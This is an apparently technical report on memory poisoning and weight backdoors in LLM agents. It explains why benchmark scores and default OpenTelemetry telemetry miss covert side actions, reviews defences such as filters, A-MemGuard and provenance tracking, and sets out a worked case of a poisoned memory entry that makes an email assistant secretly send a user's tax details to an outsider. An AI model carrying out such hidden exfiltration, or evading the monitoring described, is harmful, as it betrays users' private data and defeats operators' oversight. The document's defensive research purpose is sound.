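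Scoring each topic separately helps far more. An agent that normally gets 80% of tax questions right would fail five in a row only about once in 3,000 tries, so five failures out of five would be strong evidence that something is wrong. The overall average dilutes those failures with thousands of tasks on other subjects. But scoring by topic works only if the tests include the affected topic and the backdoor makes the answers worse.

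### Marking that ignores the side action

A careful attacker does not change the agent's answers to ordinary tasks, so $s_1$ equals $s_0$, the fall $\Delta$ is zero, and no sample size can reveal a difference. The fall was close to zero for Piet and colleagues' email assistant on Gemini 3.1 Pro with three of the four memory types.

Some tests check the result of the agent's work as well as its reply, but they can miss extra actions if they check only for what the user requested. For example, a test of a calendar assistant may check that the requested meeting is in the calendar. The agent will still pass if it also invited an outsider, unless the test compares the whole calendar with the expected one.

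Unlike a backdoor in an agent's memory, a backdoor in a model's weights is present even when the memory starts empty. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, built one called Back-Reveal by fine-tuning (further training) three open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. When a request contains certain ordinary words from a field such as medicine, the agent retrieves information about the user from its session memory, sends it to the attacker in what looks like a search request, and then answers the question.

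The tampering barely affected the models' scores on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark that uses another model to mark answers out of 10:

| Model | Before tampering | After tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.89 | 7.82 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 8.05 | 7.98 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8.21 | 8.14 |

Each model lost 0.07 points, or 0.9%. Over three runs, the scores had standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.06, so the loss is not much larger than the normal variation between runs. Even a tester who noticed the loss could not conclude that the model had a backdoor, since harmless fine-tuning can also change a score slightly.

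In Zhang and Pei's other tests, the backdoor activated in at least 94% of 1,000 requests with the trigger. They also gave each model 5,000 general requests to see how often the backdoor activated by mistake. With two-word triggers, it did so in 10 to 15 requests per model (0.2% to 0.3%). Someone marking only the answers would probably have missed these activations, because the attack leaves almost no signal in the visible response. Zhang and Pei counted them by searching the tool calls for a memory lookup followed by a request to the attacker's server.

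If 0.2% of ordinary tasks activate the backdoor by accident, about 1,500 tasks give a 95% chance of at least one activation. Ordinary tasks can therefore expose such a backdoor if the tester examines the tool calls. A real tester would find this harder than Zhang and Pei did, because they knew the server's address. A better-made trigger is also activated by accident less often. With five words, the rate fell to 0.1%, which doubles the number of tasks needed.

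### How published memory attacks affected ordinary scores

Attack papers report scores on ordinary tasks because keeping them high is one of the attacker's aims. AgentPoison, by Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), includes this aim in its formal objective, which is for the agent to take the attacker's action when the trigger is present and otherwise act as before. A well-made backdoor therefore leaves the agent's score high, so a good score does not show that an agent has none.

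Chen and colleagues attacked three agents running on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 models. They added 20 false records to a driving agent's memory of 23,000, 4 to a question-answering agent's store of 10,000 passages, and 2 to a health-record agent's memory of 700. The trigger was a short, unusual phrase that had to appear in the request, so an ordinary test would almost never include it. They measured how often each agent acted correctly on requests without the phrase.

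The reported average loss of accuracy is 0.74 percentage points, but the results varied more than this suggests. Across the 12 combinations of agent, model and search method, the change in accuracy ranged from a fall of 4.0 points to a rise of 3.3. The average loss is 0.74 points only if each rise is counted as zero. With the rises included, the average change is very close to zero.

Piet and colleagues cite a success rate of over 80% for AgentPoison, but that figure matches how often the search returned only poisoned records. The attack achieved its final aim in about 63% of triggered cases.

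*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack carried out through ordinary queries, and tests it mainly on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each attack had a victim term, such as a patient's number, and a target to which the agent should switch, such as another patient. The researchers tried nine such pairs for each combination of agent and dataset. To measure side effects, they compared the agent's score with and without the attack on requests that deliberately left out the victim term, which is the attack's trigger.

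The table shows the effect on ordinary tasks alongside the attack's success when the trigger was present. The AgentPoison rows give the range over four combinations of model and search method, and the MINJA rows give averages over nine pairs.

| Attack and agent | Ordinary tasks per comparison | Change in ordinary score, in points | Attack success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, driving | 250 | −0.7 to +0.4 | 55–60% |
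| AgentPoison, question answering | 229 | −4.0 to 0 | 59–73% |
| AgentPoison, health records | 100 | −0.1 to +3.3 | 54–69% |
| MINJA, patient records (GPT-4) | 30 | −0.7 | 57% |
| MINJA, medication records (GPT-4) | 30 | 0.0 | 90% |
| MINJA, shopping (GPT-4) | 30 | −1.5 | 77% |
| MINJA, shopping (GPT-4o) | 30 | −0.7 | 99% |
| MINJA, exam questions (GPT-4 and GPT-4o) | 10 | −10.0 | 69% |

Apart from the exam questions, these attacks had little visible effect on ordinary work, but the tests were small. In a set of 30 tasks, one changed result moves the score by 3.3 points, and changes for individual MINJA pairs ranged from a fall of 13.3 points to a rise of 10. The MINJA averages for health records and shopping are uncertain by roughly 4 to 7 points either way. For AgentPoison's question-answering agent, the difference between two independent runs has a margin of error of about 9 points. The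 results rule out large losses but not losses of a few points, which a larger test might have detected.

A test that included the victim term would have exposed MINJA quickly, because the attack makes the answer wrong. An operator who asked the poisoned GPT-4 agent about the victim's medication would have seen the wrong drug nine times out of ten. The attack stays hidden because any given term rarely comes up. If questions were spread evenly over a hospital's 50,000 patients, a random test would need about 150,000 questions for a 95% chance of including the patient under attack. Back-Reveal and the tax backdoor are even harder to notice, because the answer stays useful even when the trigger is present.

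The models in these experiments are old or small by the standards of late 2026, so the success rates are weak evidence about current agents. However, the reason ordinary scores stay good does not depend on the model's strength, because the model receives the poisoned record only if the software retrieves it.

### Tests that stop too early

A tester may also examine the right agent with the right memory too early, before the attack has any visible effect. Researchers at the universities of Regina and Calgary examined 2,614 simulated attack sequences against agents with memory, as one of them writes in *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* (Homeland Security News Wire, 2026). The attacks used chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Those that waited for a trigger or worked by slow drift could pass checks of individual steps and go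 unnoticed until their effects appeared in later interactions.

Each step may look harmless by itself, because an assistant saves preferences and sends emails every day. The tax attack becomes clear only when someone connects the email to an entry that came from a stranger's message weeks earlier. *MemPoison* found the same weakness in defences that inspect records only as the agent writes them, before any trigger has appeared.

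A longer copy of the article, on Stuff, adds that some attacks looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at another before they took effect, so checking once more after a fixed wait could still miss them. The article supports following an agent over many interactions, but it does not name the models or give miss rates, so it does not support any particular estimate of how much a step-by-step check would miss.

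Teams that compare each week's score only with the last can also miss slow drift. A loss of 0.2 points a week would add up to about 10 points in a year, but a test of a few hundred tasks could not detect such a small change from one week to the next. Comparing each score with a fixed early baseline would eventually show the loss, if the drift affects ordinary answers at all.

### When a falling score is a useful warning

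Some poisoned records do harm ordinary work, most clearly in the MINJA experiments with exam questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. For each question, the agent retrieved the five most similar past questions as worked examples. After the attack, on average only about 3.2 of the five were harmless. Dong and colleagues suggest that this left the model with too few good examples, and the score improved when they let the agent retrieve more records.

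The size of the drop is uncertain. Each pair had only 10 test questions, so one extra mistake lowered the score by 10 points. Six of the nine pairs lost 10 or 20 points and the other three did not change, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the paper lists the same nine changes for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Two models would rarely match so exactly, so it is safer to treat the two rows as one measurement.

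This crowding should be most visible in a new memory. The exam agent started with an empty store and received only 30 ordinary questions alongside the attacker's. As honest records accumulate, ordinary requests should retrieve fewer poisoned ones, and the warning sign in the ordinary score should fade, but the attack may still succeed. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on patient records but only from 98.9% to 97.8% on shopping. An established shopping agent could therefore remain almost fully vulnerable while its ordinary score looks normal.

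Ordinary tests are more useful against crude attacks. Chen and colleagues compared AgentPoison with four earlier attacks. On the question-answering agent with GPT-3.5 and one of the two search methods, accuracy was 66.7% without an attack and 65.7% with AgentPoison. The earlier attacks reduced it to between 50.5% and 56.6%, and a test of roughly 140 to 360 tasks per run can detect drops that large. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss from two of these attacks to worse retrieval for every request, with or without the trigger.

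A poisoned record can also lower scores by teaching the wrong action. Chen and colleagues consider records with altered actions easy to detect by checking the agent's performance, so for the driving agent they used records in which the attacker's action, a sudden stop, had been correct at the time. But they used altered actions for the other two agents, and accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by at most 4 points and sometimes rose, which suggests that the risk of detection is smaller than they imply. Such records lower scores more when everyday requests retrieve them, as happened with Srivastava and He's false records of past success, and when the test checks that the agent carried out every required step.

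An operator who sees an unexplained drop in the score can rerun the same tasks with memory switched off. If the score recovers, the cause is probably in the stored entries or in how the software retrieves them. But legitimate entries that are outdated or contradict each other can produce the same result as poisoned ones, so the operator still has to read the entries that the failed tasks retrieved.

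## What standard logs record and what they must record

An operator can read the memory entries behind a failed task or a suspicious email only if the software recorded which entries it retrieved, and under common default settings it does not. Engineers collect most telemetry, the data a running system records about itself, to check that a service is working, fast enough and within budget, and a covert side action barely affects any of these.

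### Usual telemetry in a harmless and a triggered session

Suppose a user tells the invented email assistant their income and asks about tax relief on a pension payment. In a harmless session, the memory holds no poisoned entry and the model answers at once. In a triggered session, the model first outputs a request to email the user's message to the outsider. The software sends the email and runs the model again, and the model gives the same answer as in the harmless session. The table uses invented figures and a price of $5 per million tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write.

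| Telemetry | Harmless tax session | Triggered tax session |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | None | None, because the mail server accepts the email |
| Delay before the answer | 4 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Tokens | 3,400 | 7,000 |
| Cost | 1.7 cents | 3.5 cents |
| User rating | Good | Good |
| Final response | Correct answer | The same answer |
| Tool calls | None | One email to an outside address |

The triggered session uses twice as many tokens as the harmless one, but it doesn't stand out among the assistant's other work. A request to find out what the accountant wanted may take four model calls: one to search the mailbox, two to open messages and one to reply. An alarm set at 7 seconds or 7,000 tokens would also go off for ordinary requests like this. The thefts are hard to see in monthly totals too. If the average session uses 8,000 tokens, the five thefts add 18,000 tokens to a total of 80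 million, or about 9 cents to a bill of $400. An operator who compared tax questions only with other tax questions would see the difference, but would first have to suspect that the trigger involved tax.

Error logs are more useful when an attack fails. If the outsider's mailbox has closed, the email bounces and the error log contains an address that nobody in the company recognises. User ratings help only when the user notices something wrong, which doesn't happen when a covert attack succeeds.

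Only the tool calls differ in kind between the two sessions, but counting them would not reveal the theft. If the assistant sends email in a quarter of its sessions, a monthly chart will show about 2,500 emails. Chance alone will move that number by about 43 either way, so five more emails will not stand out. The recipient's address does reveal the theft, so the log has to include the details of each call as well as the tool's name.

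### Data never recorded and data never examined

Sometimes the log contains the evidence, but nobody looks at it. In the simulated banking agent that Lee and colleagues studied, the unrequested payment was one of only two entries in the tool-call log. An operator with such a log can still find the payment months later by searching the log or having someone review it.

A later search cannot find evidence that the software never recorded. Repeating the retrieval may not help either, because the memory has probably changed. The software may have merged the poisoned entry with another one or deleted it to make room. A model can also respond differently to the same input. Better logging only captures events after the operator turns it on.

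Data that the software recorded and then deleted is as hard to recover as data it never recorded. To save money, operators of busy services often keep detailed records for only a sample of sessions. If the software keeps a random 10% of sessions, the chance that it keeps no record of any of the month's five thefts is $0.9^5$, or 59%. If the retention period is short, an operator may still have the record of the theft after the system has deleted the record of the session that saved the entry.

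For each kind of telemetry, an operator should check whether the software records it, how long it is kept, and whether any person or program examines it.

### What a log of tool calls can show about memory

Even a complete tool-call log may contain no sign of the agent's memory. Leong's preprint *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) examines how much a defender can learn from this log alone. In the main attack, a malicious document plants a rule in the agent's memory, and in a later session the agent follows the rule by emailing information to an outside address. The monitor has access to the names, order and times of the tool calls, but not to the user's messages, the memory or the recipients of emails.

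With explicit retrieval, the agent can read memory only by calling a tool. If the attacker's address is stored only in memory, the agent must make that call before it sends the email, so the log contains a read followed by a send. With implicit retrieval, the log contains only the send.

Leong compared the two designs by running each 60 times on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. One agent, built with the open-source framework LangGraph, had to use a tool to fetch memory entries. The other had only email tools, and a separate search component found entries by meaning and added them to the model's input.

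| Retrieval | Successful attacks | Successful attacks that showed a read before the send |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 39 | 39 |
| Implicit | 57 | 0 |

The second agent had no memory tool, so its log could not have contained a read. The zero therefore does not measure how often agents avoid detection. The result shows that attacks can succeed on such a design and that the log then contains no clue to where the instruction came from.

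For explicit retrieval, Leong also gathered eight groups of tests. They covered four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-32B), two ways of looking up an entry, by exact name or by meaning, and two ways of getting data out, by email or by sharing a document. All 289 successful attacks showed the read first. That is less evidence than it sounds, because the 289 successes came from only 87 different scenarios, and repeated runs of one scenario nearly always gave the same result. If $n$ scenarios produce no exception, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of exceptions is about

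$$u = \frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2}$$

The smallest group had 7 scenarios and the largest 33, so the upper limits range from 35% down to 10.4%. Leong had set a target of 10% before running the tests, and no single group met it, since a group would have needed 35 scenarios to do so.

The stronger support for the result is that an agent cannot send data to an address it does not yet have. This argument fails if the agent can get the address some other way. In one early experiment with implicit retrieval, 7 of 40 successful attacks sent data to an attacker's address other than the one planted in that scenario. The models may have memorized the other address in training or picked it up from material that several scenarios shared.

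Leong is the sole author, and no other laboratory has repeated the work. In the current version, Leong withdraws several earlier claims, including an evaluation on newer models, which could not be regenerated, and the claim to have met the 10% target. Leong previously recommended the read-then-send pattern as a first filter for alarms but now rejects that use, because harmless sessions that use memory show the same pattern.

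Leong also withdrew a claim about agents that seldom used their memory tool to fetch an entry when the software had already supplied the instruction. He had first concluded that the agents chose not to look. A follow-up kept the text in the model's input the same and changed only the contents of the store. GPT-4.1 fetched the planted entry in all 108 trials when the store held it and in none of 108 when it didn't. The earlier agents had found nothing to fetch. This is mildly good news for operators because a memory tool may leave a trace even if the software has also put the entry in the model's input.

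When retrieval is implicit, the tool-call log still records part of the attack. It includes the email, whose destination may reveal the attack if the log lists recipients. If the agent saved the poisoned entry with a tool call, the log includes that earlier call too. But nothing in the log links the saved entry to the email. An operator can restore that link by having the memory software log its own retrievals, and Leong points out that common telemetry standards already provide for this.

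### What the OpenTelemetry conventions provide

The main standard is OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines a common format for telemetry. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and named fields. The April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines spans for model calls, retrievals and tool calls. The normal record includes some fields whenever the information is available, but an operator has to switch on the fields marked "opt-in".

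| Operation | In the normal record, where available | Only after opting in |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Model, conversation identifier, token counts, type of error | System prompt, other input, output |
| Retrieval | Identifier of the data source, number of results requested, type of error | Search query, identifiers and relevance scores of the results |
| Tool call | Tool name, call identifier, type of error | Arguments and result |

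With these defaults, the record of the tax theft would show that the software searched the memory and that the assistant used its email tool, but not which entries the search returned, who received the email or what it contained. Leong is right that an operator can close this gap with existing tools, but installing them isn't enough.

Older software may not record retrievals. The database company Greptime (2026) lists the retrieval span as an addition in version 1.40 of OpenTelemetry's conventions. OpenTelemetry tells developers whose software follows version 1.36 or earlier to keep producing the old format until the operator chooses the new one. An operator who updates such software without choosing the new format may therefore still get no retrieval spans.

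A retrieval is also defined narrowly, as a request to a vector database (a store searched by meaning) or another search system. An explicit list of memories involves no search, so it doesn't count as a retrieval. Its contents would appear among the system instructions if the operator has opted in to recording them.

The conventions for memory itself are newer and less settled. In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository so they could develop at their own pace. The old list of fields, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, includes retrieval among its standard operations but no memory operation. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article from the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the new repository defines memory operations, but that the conventions still had the status "Development" and the repository had made no official release by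 21 August.

A draft contribution from February by the developer nagkumar91 (2026) proposes fields for memory spans in Mem0, one of the systems that Yang and colleagues tested. The fields include an identifier for the entry, the scope of the memory (a user, an agent or a session) and the number of search results. Recording the entry's text is again opt-in. An identifier for each entry would be a real improvement, but none of the proposed fields records the email or web page the entry came from. The old official list has no such field either, so operators will probably have to add their own.

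A logging convention only describes the format of a record. Wang notes that spans appear only if the agent framework or added software produces them. An operator can check this in a few minutes by saving a harmless note, starting a new session that should use it, and looking in the log for both the save and the later use.

### A minimum event record

To trace a side action back to its origin, an operator needs records of memory writes, memory retrievals, actions and final responses. The identifiers in these records matter as much as the contents, because without them the operator can't link one event to another.

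| Event | Contents | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Write, including changes and deletions | Time, full text, and whether the user, the agent or the memory software made the change | Entry and version, session, every source the text may have come from |
| Retrieval | Time, explicit or implicit, relevance score, whether the entry reached the model's input | Entry and version, session, model call |
| Action | Time, tool, full arguments, result | Tool call, the model call that requested it, session |
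| Final response | The user's request and the text the user saw, or a note that there was none | Session, model call |

Only the entry identifier can link the session in which a memory attack begins to the one in which it does its damage, because the entry appears in both. A conversation identifier joins events only within a single session. The entry identifier needs a version number because memory software rewrites entries. Without one, an operator who traces an April theft to an entry may find text that the software changed in May.

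The list of sources is the entry's provenance, the record of what it was derived from. Provenance is simple to record when a user types a note. It is harder when a model summarises a session in which the agent opened twelve emails, because nobody can be sure which emails shaped a given sentence. The safe choice is to list all twelve, along with any older memory entries that were in the model's input. The list will often include sources that had no effect on the entry, but it will also include the email that carried the attack. An operator can also use it to find entries derived from a poisoned one, and defences that put taint labels on untrusted material need the same information.

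The log must record separately which entries a search returned and which ones the model received, because the software may find twenty entries and have room for only eight. If the memory is an explicit list, the software can record the list's version instead of naming every entry at every turn. If the memory is a full conversation history, the software can record which part of it was included.

The log must record the full arguments of each action. If it records only the tool's name and the status "sent", a reader cannot tell a reply to the accountant from a theft. The log must also include the identifier of the model call that requested the action. This identifier is easy to overlook, but it links the action to the exact input the model had.

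The log must include the user's request because a side action is one the user didn't ask for. Without the request, an email to an unfamiliar address could be either a side action or what the user wanted. Sessions that run on a schedule have no new request, so the software should record the standing task instead.

The software that runs the tools and the memory should log all these events, rather than the agent, because agents leave most of their actions out of their reports. The agent should also have no permission to change the log, because a poisoned memory entry could cause it to delete the evidence.

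### One theft in two logs

Suppose the outsider's message reached the assistant on 3 March and a user mentioned tax on 14 April. The table compares a log of the agent's tool calls and their full arguments to the minimum event record. The identifiers are invented.

| What happened | Tool-call log | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March: the assistant opens email E-77 while summarising the day's mail | Opened E-77 | The same, with session S-210 |
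| 3 March: the memory software saves an entry based on it | Nothing | Write: entry M-418, version 1, made by the memory software, source E-77, session S-210 |
| 14 April, 15:40:02: a user asks about tax, and the software retrieves three entries | Nothing | Retrieval: implicit, entries M-102, M-377 and M-418, given to model call C-1 in session S-946 |
| 15:40:05: the assistant emails the user's message to the outsider | Email sent, with recipient and text | The same, with tool call T-1, requested by model call C-1 |
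| 15:40:09: the assistant answers the tax question | Nothing | The user's request and the answer, written by model call C-2, with no mention of the email |

An operator with only the tool-call log can see that an email went to an unfamiliar address, but has to ask the user whether they wanted it sent. If they didn't, the cause probably wasn't a prompt injection in that session, because the assistant had opened nothing before it sent the email. It could be a poisoned memory entry, a backdoor in the model's weights or a bug. The operator can limit the damage by blocking the address and searching for other emails to it. But if the cause is a poisoned entry and the operator replaces the model instead, the entry stays in place and an attacker with a second address can continue.

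With the full record, the operator can trace the email back to its source. The email came from model call C-1, which received three entries. One of them, M-418, contains the outsider's address. Its write record shows that the memory software created it from E-77, a message from outside the company, not from anything the user said. The operator can then list every other session whose input included M-418, including those in which the attack failed.

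This path does not strictly prove that M-418 caused the email, because the record shows what the model received but not which part it acted on. The matching address is strong evidence here. If the entry instead referred to a contact stored elsewhere, the operator would need to compare several incidents. For example, if M-418 appeared in all five thefts and M-102 in only two, M-102 would be a less likely cause.

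With explicit retrieval, the tool-call log would also have shown the assistant fetching M-418 shortly before the email. That would be enough to identify the entry, but still not the message it came from.

### Storage and private data

Storage is seldom a good reason for a small operator to omit these records. The example assistant's 10,000 monthly sessions, at 8,000 tokens each and about four bytes per token, produce about 320 megabytes of text a month, or roughly 4 gigabytes a year. A service with 10 million sessions a day at 100,000 tokens each would produce 4 terabytes a day, which is a real expense. Much of this text is repeated, because the software resends the earlier conversation and any list of memories to the model at every step. Storing each text once and referring to it by an identifier removes most of the duplication.

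Log retention matters more for memory attacks than for most faults. In the example, 42 days passed between the write and the theft, so a log kept for only 30 days would have lost the link to E-77. Write records should last as long as the entries they describe, plus enough time for an investigation. Amazon Bedrock Agents, for example, lets developers keep session summaries for up to 365 days, so the write records for summaries kept that long should last more than a year.

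Private data is the harder problem. A record of the tax session contains the user's income, and so does the logged copy of the email to the outsider. The log holds the same kind of data the attacker wanted, but for thousands of users, and anyone who breaks into it can take it all at once. This is a good reason for the cautious defaults. OpenTelemetry tells developers not to record inputs and outputs unless an operator asks for them, citing storage costs, regulation and the need for separate access rules.

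The same page describes a compromise for production systems, in which the operator keeps sensitive text in separate storage with its own access controls and puts only references to it in the spans. Engineers monitoring errors and delays then never see users' messages, but an investigator can open the relevant text when there is cause. The operator can also delete the full text of requests and responses after a few weeks but keep identifiers, times, tool names and recipients for a year or more, since these take little space and reveal less.

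The text of memory entries should not expire so early, because investigators need it to recognise a poisoned entry. Some operators may prefer to keep only a fingerprint, a short code computed from the text. A fingerprint can show that an entry has changed, but not what it used to contain. It is also weak protection for guessable data such as email addresses, since anyone can compute the codes of likely addresses and compare them with the stored one.

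When a user tells the assistant to forget a note, the user may reasonably expect it to disappear from the log as well, and privacy law may require that. But if deleting a note always erases its text from the log, an attacker can remove the evidence by writing an entry that tells the agent to delete it after use. A workable rule is to always keep the identifiers and a record of the deletion, erase the logged text when the user directly asks for it, and hold that text for a fixed period when the agent or the memory software made the deletion.

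Operators also need to know what their logging software cuts. OpenTelemetry lets developers filter or shorten recorded messages, and warns that long ones may exceed the limits of the systems that store them. A log that keeps only the first part of each text may omit a hostile sentence late in a long email and still look complete. If the software must shorten text, it should mark the cut, and it should never cut memory entries or the recipients of outgoing messages.

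## Checking and restricting what enters memory

Logs help an operator trace a theft after it happens. An operator can also act earlier by checking what the agent saves and limiting what it may do with saved text from outside. Checks on the content of entries catch only some of the poisoned ones. Rules based on where text came from give stronger protection, but they also block some ordinary work.

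### Four routes into memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* identifies four write channels, the routes by which text enters an agent's long-term memory.

| Write channel | What starts the write | What decides the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A direct instruction to remember something | The instruction itself |
| Standing policy | Any text the agent meets during a task | The model, following a general rule in the system prompt about what to save |
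| Compaction | The model's input fills up or the session ends | The model, summarising the session |
| Learned procedure | The agent finishes a task that looks reusable | The model, turning its own steps into a stored skill |

Only the first channel requires an explicit instruction to save something. In the invented example, the memory software saved the tax entry while the assistant was summarising the day's email, so a check that looks only for such instructions could have missed it.

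The study lists nine weaknesses that make these channels exploitable. Two are in the model, which can mistake data for instructions and cannot reliably tell which source a statement came from. Two are in the prompts, where rules about what to save are often vague and instructions for writing summaries rarely tell the model to treat outside text differently. The other five are in the surrounding software. It mixes all sources in one input and stores what the model decides to save without checking it. Long outside documents can trigger compaction while hostile text is still in the input. New skills also go unchecked, and an agent that refines its own skills may keep a hostile step and build later versions around it. An operator usually can't repair the model but can change the prompts and the software.

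### Agents that save more are easier to poison

The study's benchmark, MPBench, contains 3,240 attacks and 2,997 harmless examples. After each attack, a language model compares the agent's memory with what the attacker wanted to store. The researchers call the rate of matches the attack success rate, though it counts only stored entries, not side actions. If there is a match, the agent receives a related request in a new session, and the language model checks whether the agent's behaviour reflects the stored text. The researchers tested two personal agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, running on GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model from 2025.

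| What the hostile text does | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: influenced a later session, if stored | HERMES: stored | HERMES: influenced a later session, if stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands the agent to remember | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Gives a command that waits for the user's reply | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Repeats a message so that a summary includes it | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
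| States a plausible falsehood | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| Gives a false record of past success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Adds a step to a learned procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |

Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives the share of attempts that influenced a later session. It is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

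The researchers attribute the difference to the agents' designs. HERMES saves more freely, compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters, and copies the memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. This explanation is plausible, but the agents also differ in other ways, and the experiment did not test these features separately. The benchmark also supplied the hostile text for email, Slack and web pages in a block labelled as outside data, which is easier to distrust than text returned by a real tool.

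Even so, a narrow rule about what to save is an easy first step. The example assistant could save a user's language, working hours and preferred format, but nothing about where to send messages.

### Screening the text

The most familiar check is a filter that classifies text as hostile or not. The software can run the filter on an incoming email or on an entry the model has written for memory, before saving it. If the filter flags the text, the software can drop it, remove the suspicious part or hold it for review.

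MPBench tested four existing prompt-injection defences on incoming text. The last two columns separate attacks that contain recognisable commands or triggers from those written as ordinary facts, records or tasks.

| Defence | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged | Caught, with recognisable commands | Caught, without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
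| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |

PromptArmor, which used a 70-billion-parameter language model as its filter, did best. If the example assistant read 10,000 harmless emails a month, PromptArmor would flag about 100 of them, or 1%. It would still miss a third of the attacks, including more than half of those without recognisable commands. Adapting the filters to memory poisoning helped only a little. PIGuard's detection rate rose to 47.67%, but it then flagged 5.33% of harmless texts, and PromptArmor's detection rate fell to 61.6%.

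Better training can't fully solve this problem, because a false statement about a company's procedures can read exactly like a true one. The filter has only the wording, without the facts that would show whether the statement is true or the future request that would make it harmful. *MemIncept* also demonstrates that individually harmless entries can together lead the agent to a harmful action, so a filter that checks one entry at a time cannot assess their combined effect.

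Screening is still useful against crude attacks and for catching features that a program can check without judging intent. For example, the invented tax entry contains an outside email address. A rule that holds every new entry containing an email address or a link until the user approves it would catch this entry, regardless of the rest of its text.

### Comparing entries with each other

Another approach is to check whether an entry steers the agent differently from other entries on the same subject. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs this kind of check when the software retrieves entries.

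Suppose a user asks about tax relief and the software retrieves four memory entries. The model writes out how each entry bears on the request, and the software reduces this reasoning to a chain of entities and relations. Three chains might lead to an answer about pensions, while the fourth leads to an email to an outsider. The software scores how much each chain differs from the others and drops any entry whose score exceeds a threshold. It also keeps the rejected chain as a "lesson". Before the agent acts, the software compares the agent's plan with past lessons and makes the agent revise the plan if it resembles one.

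Wei and colleagues tested A-MemGuard on GPT-4o-mini and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, with two search methods for each. AgentPoison, which writes false records directly to the store, succeeded in every test against a health-records agent without a defence. A-MemGuard reduced the attack's success at the retrieval stage to between 0% and 2%, consistent with the paper's claim of a reduction of more than 95%, but the attack still achieved its final aim in 6% to 36% of tests. On a question-answering agent, final success fell less, from 28–54% to 18–43%. The final success rate of the query-based MINJA attack fell from about 67% to about 25%.

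A-MemGuard protected the health agent much better than a language model that audited records one at a time, which left the attack's final success rate between 72% and 100%. A-MemGuard's effect on the health agent's ordinary accuracy ranged from a loss of 11.7 points to a gain of 1.3. Its comparison worked better with more entries. In one configuration, the attack's final success rate was 42% with two retrieved entries and 4% with eight. Each extra entry also needs at least one more model call, which adds time and expense to every request that uses memory.

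A-MemGuard depends on honest entries outnumbering false ones. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that it fails when an attacker fills the store with false entries that agree with each other. A single entry has nothing to be compared with, and an adapted version in *MemForm* (2026) skipped the check in that case. The method can also mistake an honest exception for a false entry. For example, a user may really want tax questions copied to an accountant, but no other entry may resemble the one that records this.

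Large numbers of coordinated entries may be detectable from their metadata, such as which account created them and when, so *MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) examines metadata as well as content. For example, an operator might notice that one account created 50 entries on the same subject in an hour. This would not help detect the tax entry, which came from a single email.

### Looking for unusual embeddings

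Some agents search memory by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text. A program can also use embeddings to measure how far a new entry is from those already stored. *MEMSAD* (2026) proposes an anomaly detector for such agents, with a calibrated threshold.

Calibration generally begins with a set of entries the operator trusts. The software scores each one, for example by its distance from its nearest neighbours, and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share, perhaps 1%, scores above it. It then scores each new entry and holds those above the threshold. The false-positive rate should stay near 1% as long as new entries resemble the trusted set. If users start discussing a new subject, the rate can rise sharply without any attack.

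An embedding represents a text's topic and doesn't measure whether the text is legitimate. For the invented entry to be retrieved when a user asks about tax, its embedding has to be close to those of tax questions, as the embeddings of legitimate tax entries are. The method is therefore better suited to entries built around strange phrases than to ones in ordinary language. In Wei and colleagues' tests, a related filter for text to which a language model assigns low probability left AgentPoison's final success rate on the health agent at 98% to 100%.

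A defence can also look effective because researchers tested it against a weakened version of the attack. When *MEMSAD* corrected an inconsistency in how tests of AgentPoison specified requests with the trigger, the attack's measured success at retrieval rose from 25% to 100%.

### Tracking where an entry came from

Provenance tracking records the sources of each memory entry. If any of those sources was untrusted, the software restricts what the agent may do because of that entry, even if the entry looks harmless.

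Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, give each entry a digital signature, which shows who wrote it and whether anyone has changed it. A signature is not enough, because if the agent summarises a hostile email, the summary carries the agent's own valid signature. The system therefore also records the entry's parents, meaning the emails, documents and older entries that were in the model's input when it wrote the new one. Each source has a risk level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external). For a new entry $c$ with parents $P_c$, the system calculates

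$$\text{risk}(c)=\max_{p\in P_c}\;\mathbf{1}[w(p,c)>\tau]\cdot\text{risk}(p)$$

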